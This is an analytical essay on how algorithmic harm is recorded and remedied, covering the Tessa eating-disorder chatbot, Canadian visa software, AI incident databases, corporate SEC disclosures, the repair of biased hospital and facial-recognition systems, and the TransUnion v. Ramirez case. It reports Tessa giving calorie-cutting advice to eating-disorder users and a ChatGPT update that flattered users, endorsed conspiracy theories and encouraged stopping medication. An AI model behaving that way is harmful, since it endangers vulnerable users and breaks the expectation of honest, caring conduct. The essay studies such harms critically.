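In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried a chatbot called Tessa. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was promoting it while closing its helpline. Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that the advice sounded to her much like what she had heard at Weight Watchers when she was ten.

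Maxwell described the conversation on Instagram. According to the Daily Dot, NEDA's vice-president for communications commented "this is a flat out lie". By Maxwell's account, the vice-president deleted the comment after receiving screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that a psychologist, Alexis Conason, then got Tessa to produce similar advice and posted her own screenshots. NEDA took Tessa offline less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent hers.

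NEDA believed Maxwell once she had evidence it could not dismiss and a second witness with a professional title, though her experience itself had not changed. Such evidence is unusually easy to capture from a chatbot, because its output is text on the user's own screen. Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas could have photographed the letter announcing the cut to her care, but not the calculation behind it, and a renter who is never shown an advertisement has nothing to photograph.

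Her history also helped her notice the problem. She pointed out that the advice "might sound benign to the general listener", and a tester who had never had an eating disorder might well have missed the problem. This illustrates what standpoint theorists claim about experience. But her history gave her no special insight into the cause, which the organisations involved still dispute. NEDA blamed Cass, the company that ran Tessa, for adding generative AI without NEDA's knowledge. Cass's chief executive replied that the change was part of NEDA's contract.

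In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders organisation, had already sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to eat fruit between meals rather than an "unhealthy" snack such as crisps. Cass says a similar event followed in early 2023, but would not describe it, citing its privacy policy. NEDA's chief executive said she didn't know which event Cass meant. Cass also says each complaint led to a quick correction. Tessa stayed online, presumably because everyone treated the complaints as isolated mistakes.

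The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, holds press coverage of the case. But Maxwell and Conason were both testing the chatbot, and none of these accounts identifies a patient who followed its advice and became more ill. The public record is therefore stronger evidence that Tessa was dangerous than that it harmed anyone. Such patients may well exist, but someone in the middle of an eating disorder might have welcomed the advice and so had no reason to complain.

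### Guessing at the reasons

Unlike Maxwell, who could see what the system had done, people who apply to visit Canada see only a decision and how long it took. The immigration department uses software to sort visa applications from abroad by complexity and to approve the eligibility of some straightforward ones. Only human officers refuse applications, and they do not see the software's analysis.

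*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the department's official impact assessment of this software with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a longer written explanation. The answers produced an overall rating of "moderate", the second of four levels. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software only sorts applications and makes only positive decisions. Government scientists who reviewed the model praised it as transparent because it is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow.

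Applicants could not follow it because they never saw it. One posted about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter cited insufficient assets, and the poster asked whether that was "not enough". Others tried to work out whether an American visa would speed things up, or whether to apply with or without their families. A pregnant woman whose parents had failed to get visas wondered whether another refusal would count against them later. When the official processing time rose from around 210 days to over 390, people compared their own waits to estimate what the figure meant for them.

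Das and colleagues describe three mismatches between the official account and applicants' experiences. Applicants don't know the decision rules that the department uses. The rules are officially the same for everyone, but applicants believe that their nationality affects how they fare. The questionnaire also has no good place to record the harm of waiting, such as missing a wedding or giving birth without one's mother. This resembles hermeneutical injustice, except that the applicants mostly lack information rather than concepts.

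Guessing is harder for people with unusual histories, who find little useful advice, than for people with typical cases, who can learn from many others like them. Das and colleagues also suggest that applicants may shape their documents to fit their guesses about the rules, which would give officers more to check and lengthen the delays.

It is much less clear how far the software caused any of this. Posters rarely mentioned an algorithm, officers made the refusals, and long waits could reflect the number of applications. About 160 of the 3,227 posts collected (5%) were in the three groups that dealt specifically with visitor visas, and Das and colleagues do not treat them as representative. People whose applications went through faster because of the software had little reason to post. The study makes a good case that the questionnaire fails to account for waiting, but it can't show whether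 the software made waits longer or shorter.

### Ways of gathering experience

Researchers and campaigners can also interview people instead of waiting for them to post. Interviews give the fullest picture of what an experience was like, and can reveal problems that the interviewer hadn't thought to ask about. In Spain, for example, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Outside auditors interviewed women about it by telephone. Such interviews can show whether a woman understood the police's questions or was in a state to answer them. But nobody can interview a woman killed by her partner after VioGén gave her a low score, which is the worst mistake the system can make. Interviews are also a poor guide to how common a problem is, because the people who agree to talk may be unusual.

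Pooling documents or data is better for finding patterns. In Missouri, advocates gathered about 1,200 home-care assessments. A collection of that size can show how a scoring rule treats people with similar needs, which none of them could work out from their own form. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes two other examples. FairFare collects pay data from rideshare drivers, who have used the figures to organise and to help change the law. For a study in 2020 and 2021, Mozilla gave volunteers a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for such videos, and that people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Projects like these also depend on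 grants, and some shut down when the money runs out.

In user-led audits, ordinary users test a system themselves and compare results, often on social media. Dai and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking their medication. So many users posted examples that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The examples spread partly because the problem affected almost everyone and partly because many of them were funny or shocking. Reports of a fault that affects only a few hundred people and produces dull examples are unlikely to spread this way, even if the fault harms those people badly.

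Dai and colleagues therefore propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by a particular system report experiences that seem wrong to them. An administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body, combines the reports over time. If a pattern passes a threshold, the administrator acts, for example by investigating or by withdrawing an update.

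Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting bad reactions to vaccines. After covid vaccinations began, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but only an analysis of many reports established that the extra risk was largely confined to younger men. The American consumer finance regulator, by contrast, passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that came from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. Tessa's operators made the same mistake when they corrected one reply at a time.

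Comparing groups by their number of reports can mislead if some groups are more likely to report than others. Suppose a bank's algorithm treats 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A unfairly, and half of those 100 report it. It treats 200 of 1,000 applicants in group B unfairly, but only a fifth of those 200 report it. The administrator receives 50 reports from A and 40 from B, and may conclude that A is worse off, although B was treated unfairly twice as often. One remedy is to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ, though the conclusion then depends on that limit being correct. For example, if no group is more than twice as likely as another to report unfair treatment, a group that sends three times as many genuine reports per applicant must have been treated unfairly at least 1.5 times as often.

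Other weaknesses are harder to correct with arithmetic. Campaigns can flood a reporting system with false reports, a developer that runs its own can ignore what it finds, and people cannot report losses they don't know about. As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

All of these methods need a system that is already in use, whereas *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) is a method for anticipating harm while developers can still change the design. The study used 40 short scenarios about biased software for hiring or medical diagnosis. For each scenario they read, 251 students, mostly computer scientists, chose up to two likely harms from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the analysis combined its answers with the students'. In one scenario, 72% of responses predicted that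 a job applicant would lose an opportunity because the developers had tested the software on unrepresentative data.

This could help a design team think about consequences early, but it gathers opinions about imaginary people. Tantalaki and colleagues acknowledge that the students' views are not first-hand accounts, and that some students chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios with no violence in them. Each scenario received only about 16 responses. The researchers tested whether the type of bias affected the choice of harms for eight combinations of setting and role, and only one result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They also left social system harms off the list because such harms are hard to trace to particular design decisions. Participants choosing from a fixed list can't discover a harm that isn't on it, so the assessor's regress applies here too.

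### What counts as an incident

Most of what the public knows about harm from AI comes from incident databases, which collect events rather than experiences. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms it lists are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. It uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

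The OECD's list is wider than the lived-experience definition in some ways and narrower in others. It can include a worker injured while helping to build a system, and a damaged wetland that nobody visits. But a user who has to flatten her accent for a voice assistant has had an adverse experience, and it is hard to see which item on the list would cover her.

The three main databases apply different definitions. The one that holds the Tessa coverage accepts alleged harms and near misses, so an entry doesn't require that anyone suffered. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository also covers simpler software and public disputes. Human editors choose the entries in both. The OECD's monitor groups news reports automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents.

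All three rely heavily on news reports, so they over-represent large companies and events in English-speaking countries. They also count events rather than people. A common rule treats a continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one incident. Under that rule, Arkansas's cuts to the care of about 4,000 people would count as one incident, and so would the arrest of Angela Lipps. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how many people a system has harmed or how badly.

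### What companies tell investors

The databases still let people compare what happened with what companies admit could happen. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their "material" risks in regular filings, and can face legal liability if they mislead investors. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Impact materiality would also require a company to disclose risks to other people, even if these never cost the company anything. Requiring both is called double materiality.

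Supporters of the purely financial standard expect serious harm to others to appear in filings eventually, because it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues tested this for AI in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They combined the three databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. They sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the event and could check whether a company had disclosed that type of risk.

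| | Disclosed afterwards | Not disclosed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before the incident** | 845 (44.5%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| **Not disclosed before the incident** | 99 (5.2%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Two incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its chatbot Gemini generated a message telling a student to die, and Alphabet warned of that type of risk in its filings before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithm cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in either filing.

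Disclosure varies widely with the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of social system harms, which here means damage to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. None of the 65 incidents that harmed the information ecosystem had a matching disclosure. Discrimination and privacy fell in between, with matching disclosures for fewer than half of incidents.

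Even when a company's filing mentions the type of risk involved in an incident, that does not mean the company has acknowledged what happened to anybody. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. For 365 of the 951 incidents whose risk type appeared in a filing, the relevant passages covered only possible harm to the company, such as fines or damage to its reputation.

### How far to trust the numbers

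Allmendinger and colleagues could not have read all this material by hand, so they had a large language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label it according to written rules and give a supporting quotation for each label. A smaller Claude model independently labelled a sample, and a human checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

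κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of labels on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 95% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.9. The main model's agreement with the human was high, at 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for filings. Agreement between the two models was lower on who had deployed a system, at 0.66 to 0.84. Both models come from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so the human checks are stronger evidence.

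The choice of 24 risk types affects the result more. With only seven broad categories, the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed falls from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbots then counts as a warning about damage to public information. If any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure, the share falls to 33%. Companies disclosed system failures more often than social system harms at every level of detail, so that difference seems secure, even though the 2% disclosure rate for social system harms depends on how finely the risks are divided.

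The method favours companies by counting general statements about their AI as disclosure. Almost half of the valid matches in a sample relied on such a statement, such as Microsoft's that "AI algorithms may be flawed", so a stricter test would have found less disclosure.

### Is this evidence about power?

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. A person whose privacy a company has violated can complain or sue. When an algorithm makes a whole country's news worse, it is rarely clear who could do either. This difference in disclosure exists within companies as well as between them. Before the incidents in question, Alphabet had disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Microsoft had done so for 60% and none.

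This fits the view that power affects which harms get recorded, but part of it has more ordinary explanations. The SEC's rules exist to protect investors, so filings would naturally give less attention to everyone else. Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company concealed the expense. Amazon and Apple rarely disclosed even the failures that harmed them, perhaps because one failure makes little difference to such large businesses.

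Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the risk type for 85% of representational harms, but since then the figure has been 3%. This drop is also hard to explain by the power of affected people, because the groups these systems stereotype are unlikely to have gained that much leverage so quickly. Companies began to mention many kinds of AI risk at once after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they started disclosing a risk type within a year of their own incident of that type in only 6% of cases. This looks to me more like lawyers adopting a standard list of warnings than companies responding to the people they had harmed.

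The study also leaves out many of the organisations with the most power over individuals. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. Police forces, welfare departments and private companies such as OpenAI don't file. The databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company that does file, except Alphabet.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest either requiring companies to report their impact on others or having public authorities fine them for it, which would turn the harm into a financial risk. Fines might well lead companies to disclose more harms in their filings, but investors would be reading about the cost of the fine. A company could describe that cost fully without recording anything about what the affected people went through.

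## Which responses does the definition treat as adequate?

Recording a harm leaves open whether the operator should repair the system and keep it in use or abandon it. Either response might come with redress for what people have already suffered. Shelby and colleagues seem to think their account of harm rules out relying on repair. They write that because algorithmic harms have both social and technical elements, these harms "cannot be remedied by technical fixes" alone and require social and cultural change. They say this in two sentences and do not set out the steps.

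### From joint causes to social change

The argument seems to run as follows:

1. Algorithmic harm is the adverse lived experience that results from the use of a system.
2. Technical components and social power jointly cause that experience.
3. A technical repair changes only the technical components.
4. Remedying a harm requires changing everything that jointly causes it.
5. Therefore, a technical repair alone cannot remedy algorithmic harm.

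The conclusion follows from the premises, but the fourth premise does not always hold. A fire needs both fuel and oxygen, and firefighters can put it out by removing either. Likewise, if a harm occurs only when a faulty system combines with an imbalance of power, fixing the system stops the harm even if the imbalance remains. Either a correct search result or a rule against seeking warrants based on a match might have kept Angela Lipps out of jail. Joint causation therefore supports technical repair and social reform equally, and the choice between them depends on which is quicker, cheaper or more reliable.

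Critics of repair must instead assume that the harm will come back in another form if power relations stay as they are. Charley Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, compares fixing one harm after another to the arcade game whac-a-mole. Amazon's attempt to automate hiring, recounted in *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021), supports this view. In 2014 the company developed software to rank job applicants without considering their gender. But it trained the software on ten years of its own employment data, in which most employees were men, and the software marked down applicants who had attended a women's college. Amazon tried to correct this, but the software kept picking up other signs of gender, and the company eventually dropped it.

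Other faults stay fixed once they are corrected. If a vendor corrects the miscoding of cerebral palsy in a home-care algorithm, for example, the state's power over claimants gives it no reason to reintroduce the error. The definition doesn't help determine whether a harm is likely to recur, so one has to find that out case by case.

It can also be hard to decide what needs repairing. Johnson describes a task force at the University of Southern California that examined software for detecting cheating in remote exams and found a higher error rate for darker-skinned students. Mike Ananny, a communications scholar on the task force, argued that one could locate the error in the vendor's data and models, in the assumption that every student has a quiet room, in teachers who accepted the software's warnings uncritically, or in a university that had long relied on large classes and very little labour.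 Improving the vendor's models would not help a student flagged because a sibling walked into the room.

### What people have already suffered

A better argument against relying on repair is that, if the harm is what people went through, changing or stopping the system affects only what happens next and so does not redress that harm. In 2020, after governments cancelled exams because of covid, an algorithm determined many students' A-level grades, which universities use for admissions. Students and teachers protested, and the authorities replaced the algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024), in *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, point out that this still left an "algorithmic imprint", because students ended up with different grades than if the algorithm had never existed.

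This argument doesn't depend on any claim about power, and it applies to structural reform as much as to repair. A fairer society would not by itself make up for the days Tammy Dobbs spent without help. Redress is also limited, because money can replace Lipps's car but not the birthday she spent in jail.

It still doesn't follow that anybody owes redress. Shelby and colleagues offer no normative guidance on controlling harms, so a duty to provide redress needs a further premise. For example, a worker laid off for good reason would be owed compensation if the duty covered every harm, but not if it covered only wrongs. *Algorithmic Reparation* openly assumes a broader moral duty to "ameliorate, rather than aggravate" historical inequalities as they appear in code, which could require an operator to counteract disadvantages it did nothing to create.

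The definition is more useful for judging whether a response has worked, because it focuses on people's lives rather than the software's statistics. For example, halving a voice assistant's error rate counts as progress only if it makes life easier for the people who use it.

### Changing what a hospital algorithm predicts

The best-known evidence for technical repair comes from the hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black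 patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. But American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital removed this disparity, the share of Black patients among those it automatically put forward would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

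They then trained new models that differed only in what they predicted, to test how much of the problem came from the choice of target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs, and 26.7% in the model that predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new target that combined predicted costs with predicted health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, gives the reduction as 86%.

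This repair removed most of the measured disparity without giving anyone better access to healthcare, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that a remedy must change every cause of a harm. A critic could reasonably call the repair partly social, since deciding what counts as medical need is a policy choice. On that view, repair is a broader category than many of its critics suppose, because an engineer made the policy change by replacing one column of data with another.

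A stronger reply is that the 84% figure describes only scores. Obermeyer and colleagues did not follow patients to see who received extra care under the new target or whether that care improved their lives. The correction also did not help patients whom the old scores had already excluded from the programme.

Later researchers have tried to make this kind of repair easier. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the hospital case and examines which patient information an algorithm should use when its target is only a stand-in for the real outcome. Adding information can make such an algorithm worse, because some of it improves predictions of the stand-in but distorts predictions of the real outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests AEquity, a tool that compares possible targets. With a sample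 of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, the tool could identify which of three targets would produce the least bias. A hospital could run such a check before using an algorithm on patients.

According to Digital Health Insights (2026), the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, has called for equity audits of AI in healthcare and for communities to have the power to veto it. A veto goes further than better targets because it would let patients reject a system even if its scores were unbiased.

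### More accurate facial recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classified people's gender from a photo. They used photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The three products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

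The companies responded by improving their software. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a few months later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Megvii and 17% for IBM. Amazon's product, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. This difference suggests that publicly criticizing named companies helped prompt the improvements.

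Matching a face to a name is a different task from guessing someone's gender, but greater accuracy helps there too, since fewer false matches should mean fewer arrests like Lipps's. Correct matches can also harm people, though. If the police identify a protester from a photo of a march, and she is then too frightened to attend another, the correct match has led to an adverse experience. *The Fall of an Algorithm* describes tenants in Brooklyn who worked with a legal group to resist their landlord's plan to use facial recognition to control entry to their building. A more accurate system would have locked out fewer tenants by mistake, but it would also have kept a more accurate record of when each of them came home.

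Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, later campaigned with others against any police use of facial recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police forces. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would also retire the feature that guessed people's gender, which it had previously repaired. But police forces could still get facial recognition from other companies, and a false match led to Lipps's arrest five years after the moratoria began.

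The two cases suggest that repair works best when a system distributes something people want. Patients generally want extra care, so a more accurate score helps those who need it most. People under surveillance may want the operator to know less about them, so greater accuracy can leave them worse off.

### The case for repair

Defenders of incremental repair can accept that society is unjust and still object to waiting for it to change. The hospital algorithm was one of a class of tools that scored about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. Changing such a tool's target could help many patients within months, while equalising access to healthcare might take decades. Patients who are ill now have good reason to want the quicker remedy, even if it is incomplete.

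Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who studied the hospital algorithm, has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. Researchers can run an algorithm on thousands of records, change one part and run it again, but they can't do this with a doctor. If an operator abandons an algorithm, human judgement often replaces it, so the people affected may be no better off.

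Technical work can begin from lived experience. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* discusses software that Emma Pierson and colleagues built to reduce disparities in the diagnosis of knee pain. Black patients often report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. Pierson and colleagues trained their software to predict the pain that patients reported rather than the grade a radiologist would give. The standard grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain, and the software's predictions accounted for 43%. The software had evidently picked up physical signs of pain in the X-rays that the standard grades missed. This is a strong example for an operator that wants to take testimony seriously, though it was a research result and not a programme of treatment.

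Repair can succeed, but the operator usually decides what counts as a fault and when the repair is finished. *The Fall of an Algorithm* notes that repairs often address flaws defined by narrow measures while keeping the algorithm running. Obermeyer and colleagues had rare access to a commercial algorithm's scores and the underlying data. Without such access, outsiders may have to rely on the operator's claim that a repair has worked.

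### Refusal and abandonment

Refusal means that people decline to use or cooperate with a system. For example, when Amazon put AI cameras in its delivery vans, some drivers covered them with stickers. If Amazon had removed the cameras, it would have been abandoning the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* treats abandonment as an organisation's decision, usually in response to demands from the people affected, and also covers systems that an operator drops before anyone has used them.

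One advantage of abandonment is that an operator can stop using a system without understanding why it hurts people. It is also the only complete response for people who object to the system's existence, as the Brooklyn tenants did, because a report on error rates would not address that objection.

Whether abandonment reduces harm depends on what comes next. Arkansas dropped its first home-care algorithm, but people went on losing care under its successor. Someone who demands abandonment therefore needs a view about the replacement, which might be a different algorithm, a human decision or no such decision at all. Refusal can also be expensive. DeVrio and colleagues point out that ride-hailing drivers who depend on the app for their income cannot feasibly leave it.

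### Algorithmic reparation

Davis and colleagues object to most existing repairs because they aim at fairness. Computer scientists usually define fairness in one of three ways: the algorithm ignores characteristics such as race and gender, it makes errors equally often for each group, or a given score means the same level of risk whoever receives it. Davis and colleagues think all three rest on the assumption that people start from roughly equal positions. Since people don't, an algorithm that treats everyone alike will pass on old inequalities.

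"Algorithmic reparation" would instead favour groups that have historically faced discrimination. Amazon's hiring tool could have raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and possibly lowered scores for stereotypical signs of white masculinity. A court using software to predict reoffending could set a higher threshold for treating a Black defendant as high risk, partly to make up for excessive policing. Davis and colleagues would also involve archivists in selecting data and affected communities in designing systems. They think an organisation that cannot make a hiring algorithm reparative should not use one.

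Their strongest point is that no option is neutral, because a model trained on unequal records will reproduce the inequality unless somebody intervenes. They acknowledge obstacles to intervening, including public hostility to affirmative action and laws that forbid employers, lenders and courts to consider race or gender.

Another objection is that the burdens and benefits may fall on the wrong people. The women whom Amazon's software marked down would gain nothing from a later version that favoured women, unless they applied again. A man from a poor family might lose a job to make up for discrimination he had no part in. Davis and colleagues want to account for overlapping disadvantages, which would help in some of these cases, but a score can include only the disadvantages that someone has recorded.

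Legal reparation normally requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim. Davis and colleagues reply that structural oppression rarely works that way, so they use "reparation" more broadly. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. A boost for future applicants barely qualifies if reparations are redress for particular past wrongs, but fits much better if they are a way of building a more just society. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which replaces fairness with "repair and redress". By "repair" they presumably mean mending an injustice, which may not involve fixing the software.

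### Structural reform

In *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, Balch (2024) argues that the main problem is who controls algorithms. Balch adapts the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's distinction between three kinds of power: economic power, which comes from resources; state power, which comes from making and enforcing rules; and social power, which comes from people's ability to organise voluntarily. Economic power dominates because large technology companies own much of the computing power and employ many of the researchers. On this view, companies will adopt fairer or more transparent algorithms only as far as doing so does not threaten their interests.

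Wright described three ways of changing such an arrangement. Balch illustrates them with researchers designing an algorithm to distribute food at a food bank. Their first version reaches the most people by giving nearly everyone as little as possible and leaving the rest for the last person in the queue.

- A "symbiotic" change works through existing institutions. The researchers make the algorithm share food equitably, explain its decisions and let people dispute them.
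- An "interstitial" change builds alternatives in the gaps of the existing system. The researchers involve the food bank's users and ask whether some other way of distributing food would do more to reduce undernutrition.
- A "raptural" change, as Balch spells Wright's "ruptural", replaces the existing structure. The researchers ask why people cannot get healthy food in the first place, and the algorithm becomes a minor concern.

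The example shows how a technical question can distract from a more important one, since even a perfectly fair algorithm would leave people dependent on a food bank. But those people also need food now, and the symbiotic change would help them soonest. Balch accepts that such reforms are important and that the three strategies work best together.

Balch is less convincing in describing reform as "largely unsuccessful", because the paper doesn't compare how often repairs and structural changes succeed. The repair to the hospital algorithm, for example, achieved a lot, at least in theory. Structural reform also has risks, since breaking up a large company or giving a government more control would not necessarily give affected people more say.

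### What affected people do themselves

Repair and abandonment are responses from above, by operators, regulators or courts. Affected people and their allies also respond from below. DeVrio and colleagues found 169 such responses in 96 documented cases, which they collected from research papers, news reports and social media. They included a case if the source called the system algorithmic and someone without direct power over that system perceived a harm and acted on it. They sorted the responses by how people used power.

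*Protecting* means using the power one already has to make a system less harmful to oneself or others. For example, reviewers on Booking.com noticed that its algorithm gave hotels higher overall scores than they intended, so some altered their ratings to bring the scores down. This worked only up to a point, because they could not change the algorithm's rules, which made 2.5 the lowest possible score.

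*Pressuring* means trying to gain power over the operator. Uber and Lyft drivers who thought their fares were too low switched off their apps at the same time. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised prices. DeVrio and colleagues also count this as protecting, because it increased the drivers' earnings. But the companies kept control of the pricing algorithm, so drivers would have to repeat the tactic to keep benefiting.

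*Strengthening* means building the ability to protect or pressure later. San Diego residents who feared surveillance from the city's "smart" streetlights read official documents about the project, which helped them put their arguments in terms that officials would understand. They then formed a coalition, lobbied the city council and planned a press conference. Food delivery workers in China set up chat groups where they shared shortcuts and passed orders to one another.

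DeVrio and colleagues did not try to measure how effective the responses were. Their collection shows what people do, but a driver couldn't use it to decide whether to join a protest or find a workaround. It is also skewed towards responses that left a public trace. They don't necessarily approve of every response they include, such as people in Arizona slashing the tyres of self-driving cars.

The lived-experience definition gives a reason not to treat workarounds as a solution. Some of Amazon's delivery drivers brake twice at stop signs, once for the camera and once where they can actually see the road. Braking twice protects them from unfair penalties, but it is also a burden the system has put on them. When some groups must make extra effort to get a system to work for them, Shelby and colleagues class that effort as a harm in itself. DeVrio and colleagues think operators should deal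 with harms before affected people have to, especially because much of this work falls on groups that already face discrimination.

### Responses and definitions compared

People who disagree about which response is adequate may be using different definitions of harm. The table shows which responses would be adequate under each definition, assuming somebody has a duty to stop the harm and remedy its effects. The first row covers the view that harm is a fault in the software.

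| Definition of harm | Repair | Abandonment | Redress | Structural reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable error or bias | Enough once the error is small | Only if repair fails | Not required | Not required |
| Lived experience | Enough for the future if people's lives improve, whatever the error rate | If the use itself hurts people and the replacement is better | Required for what people have already gone through | If the same experience would otherwise return |
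| Setback to interests | Enough for the future if it protects what people have a stake in | If the use itself sets back their interests | Required for losses, including those people never noticed | If the same losses would otherwise return |
| Counterfactual harm | Enough for the future if it leaves nobody worse off than under the default | If no repair can achieve this | Equal to the loss compared with the default | Only if the default requires it |
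| Causal definition | Enough for the future if the system no longer causes outcomes below the default level of well-being | If no repair can achieve this | Enough to bring people up to the default level | If the system would otherwise keep causing such outcomes |
| Wrong | Not enough if the use is unjust even without errors | Required if the use is unjust | Required from the wrongdoer, perhaps as an apology where there is no loss | If the injustice is part of how the institution works |
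| Social harm | Only if it reduces injury across the population | If the system injures people on a large scale | For everyone affected, including those who never complained | Usually the main response |

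## Which experiences does the law accept as harm?

The law largely determines whether anyone has to remedy a harm. Most legal definitions of harm are narrower than the lived-experience definition, so people can suffer badly because of an algorithmic system and still have no legal claim. Legal definitions also differ, so the same fear can entitle someone to compensation under one law but not under another.

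### A terrorist alert that nobody saw

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in California with his wife and father-in-law. After they agreed on a price for a car, the dealer ran a credit check. The report came from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, and included an alert that Ramirez's name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman told him he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

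His case led to the most important American ruling on this subject, the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The software behind the alert compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. An earlier jury had punished TransUnion for matching a woman born in 1944 with someone on the list born in 1971, and had added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion then began requiring an exact match of names and calling people "potential" matches, but it still didn't compare birth dates.

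Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters about the list from TransUnion over a period of about seven months. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate. If an agency wilfully breaks this rule, consumers can claim between $100 and $1,000 each without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. The jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which an appeal court reduced to about $40 million.

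The Supreme Court reversed this decision by five votes to four. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to potential creditors during the seven months could claim damages in federal court for the inaccurate files. Excluding the other 6,332 would reduce the award from about $40 million to about $9 million, at the same amount per person.

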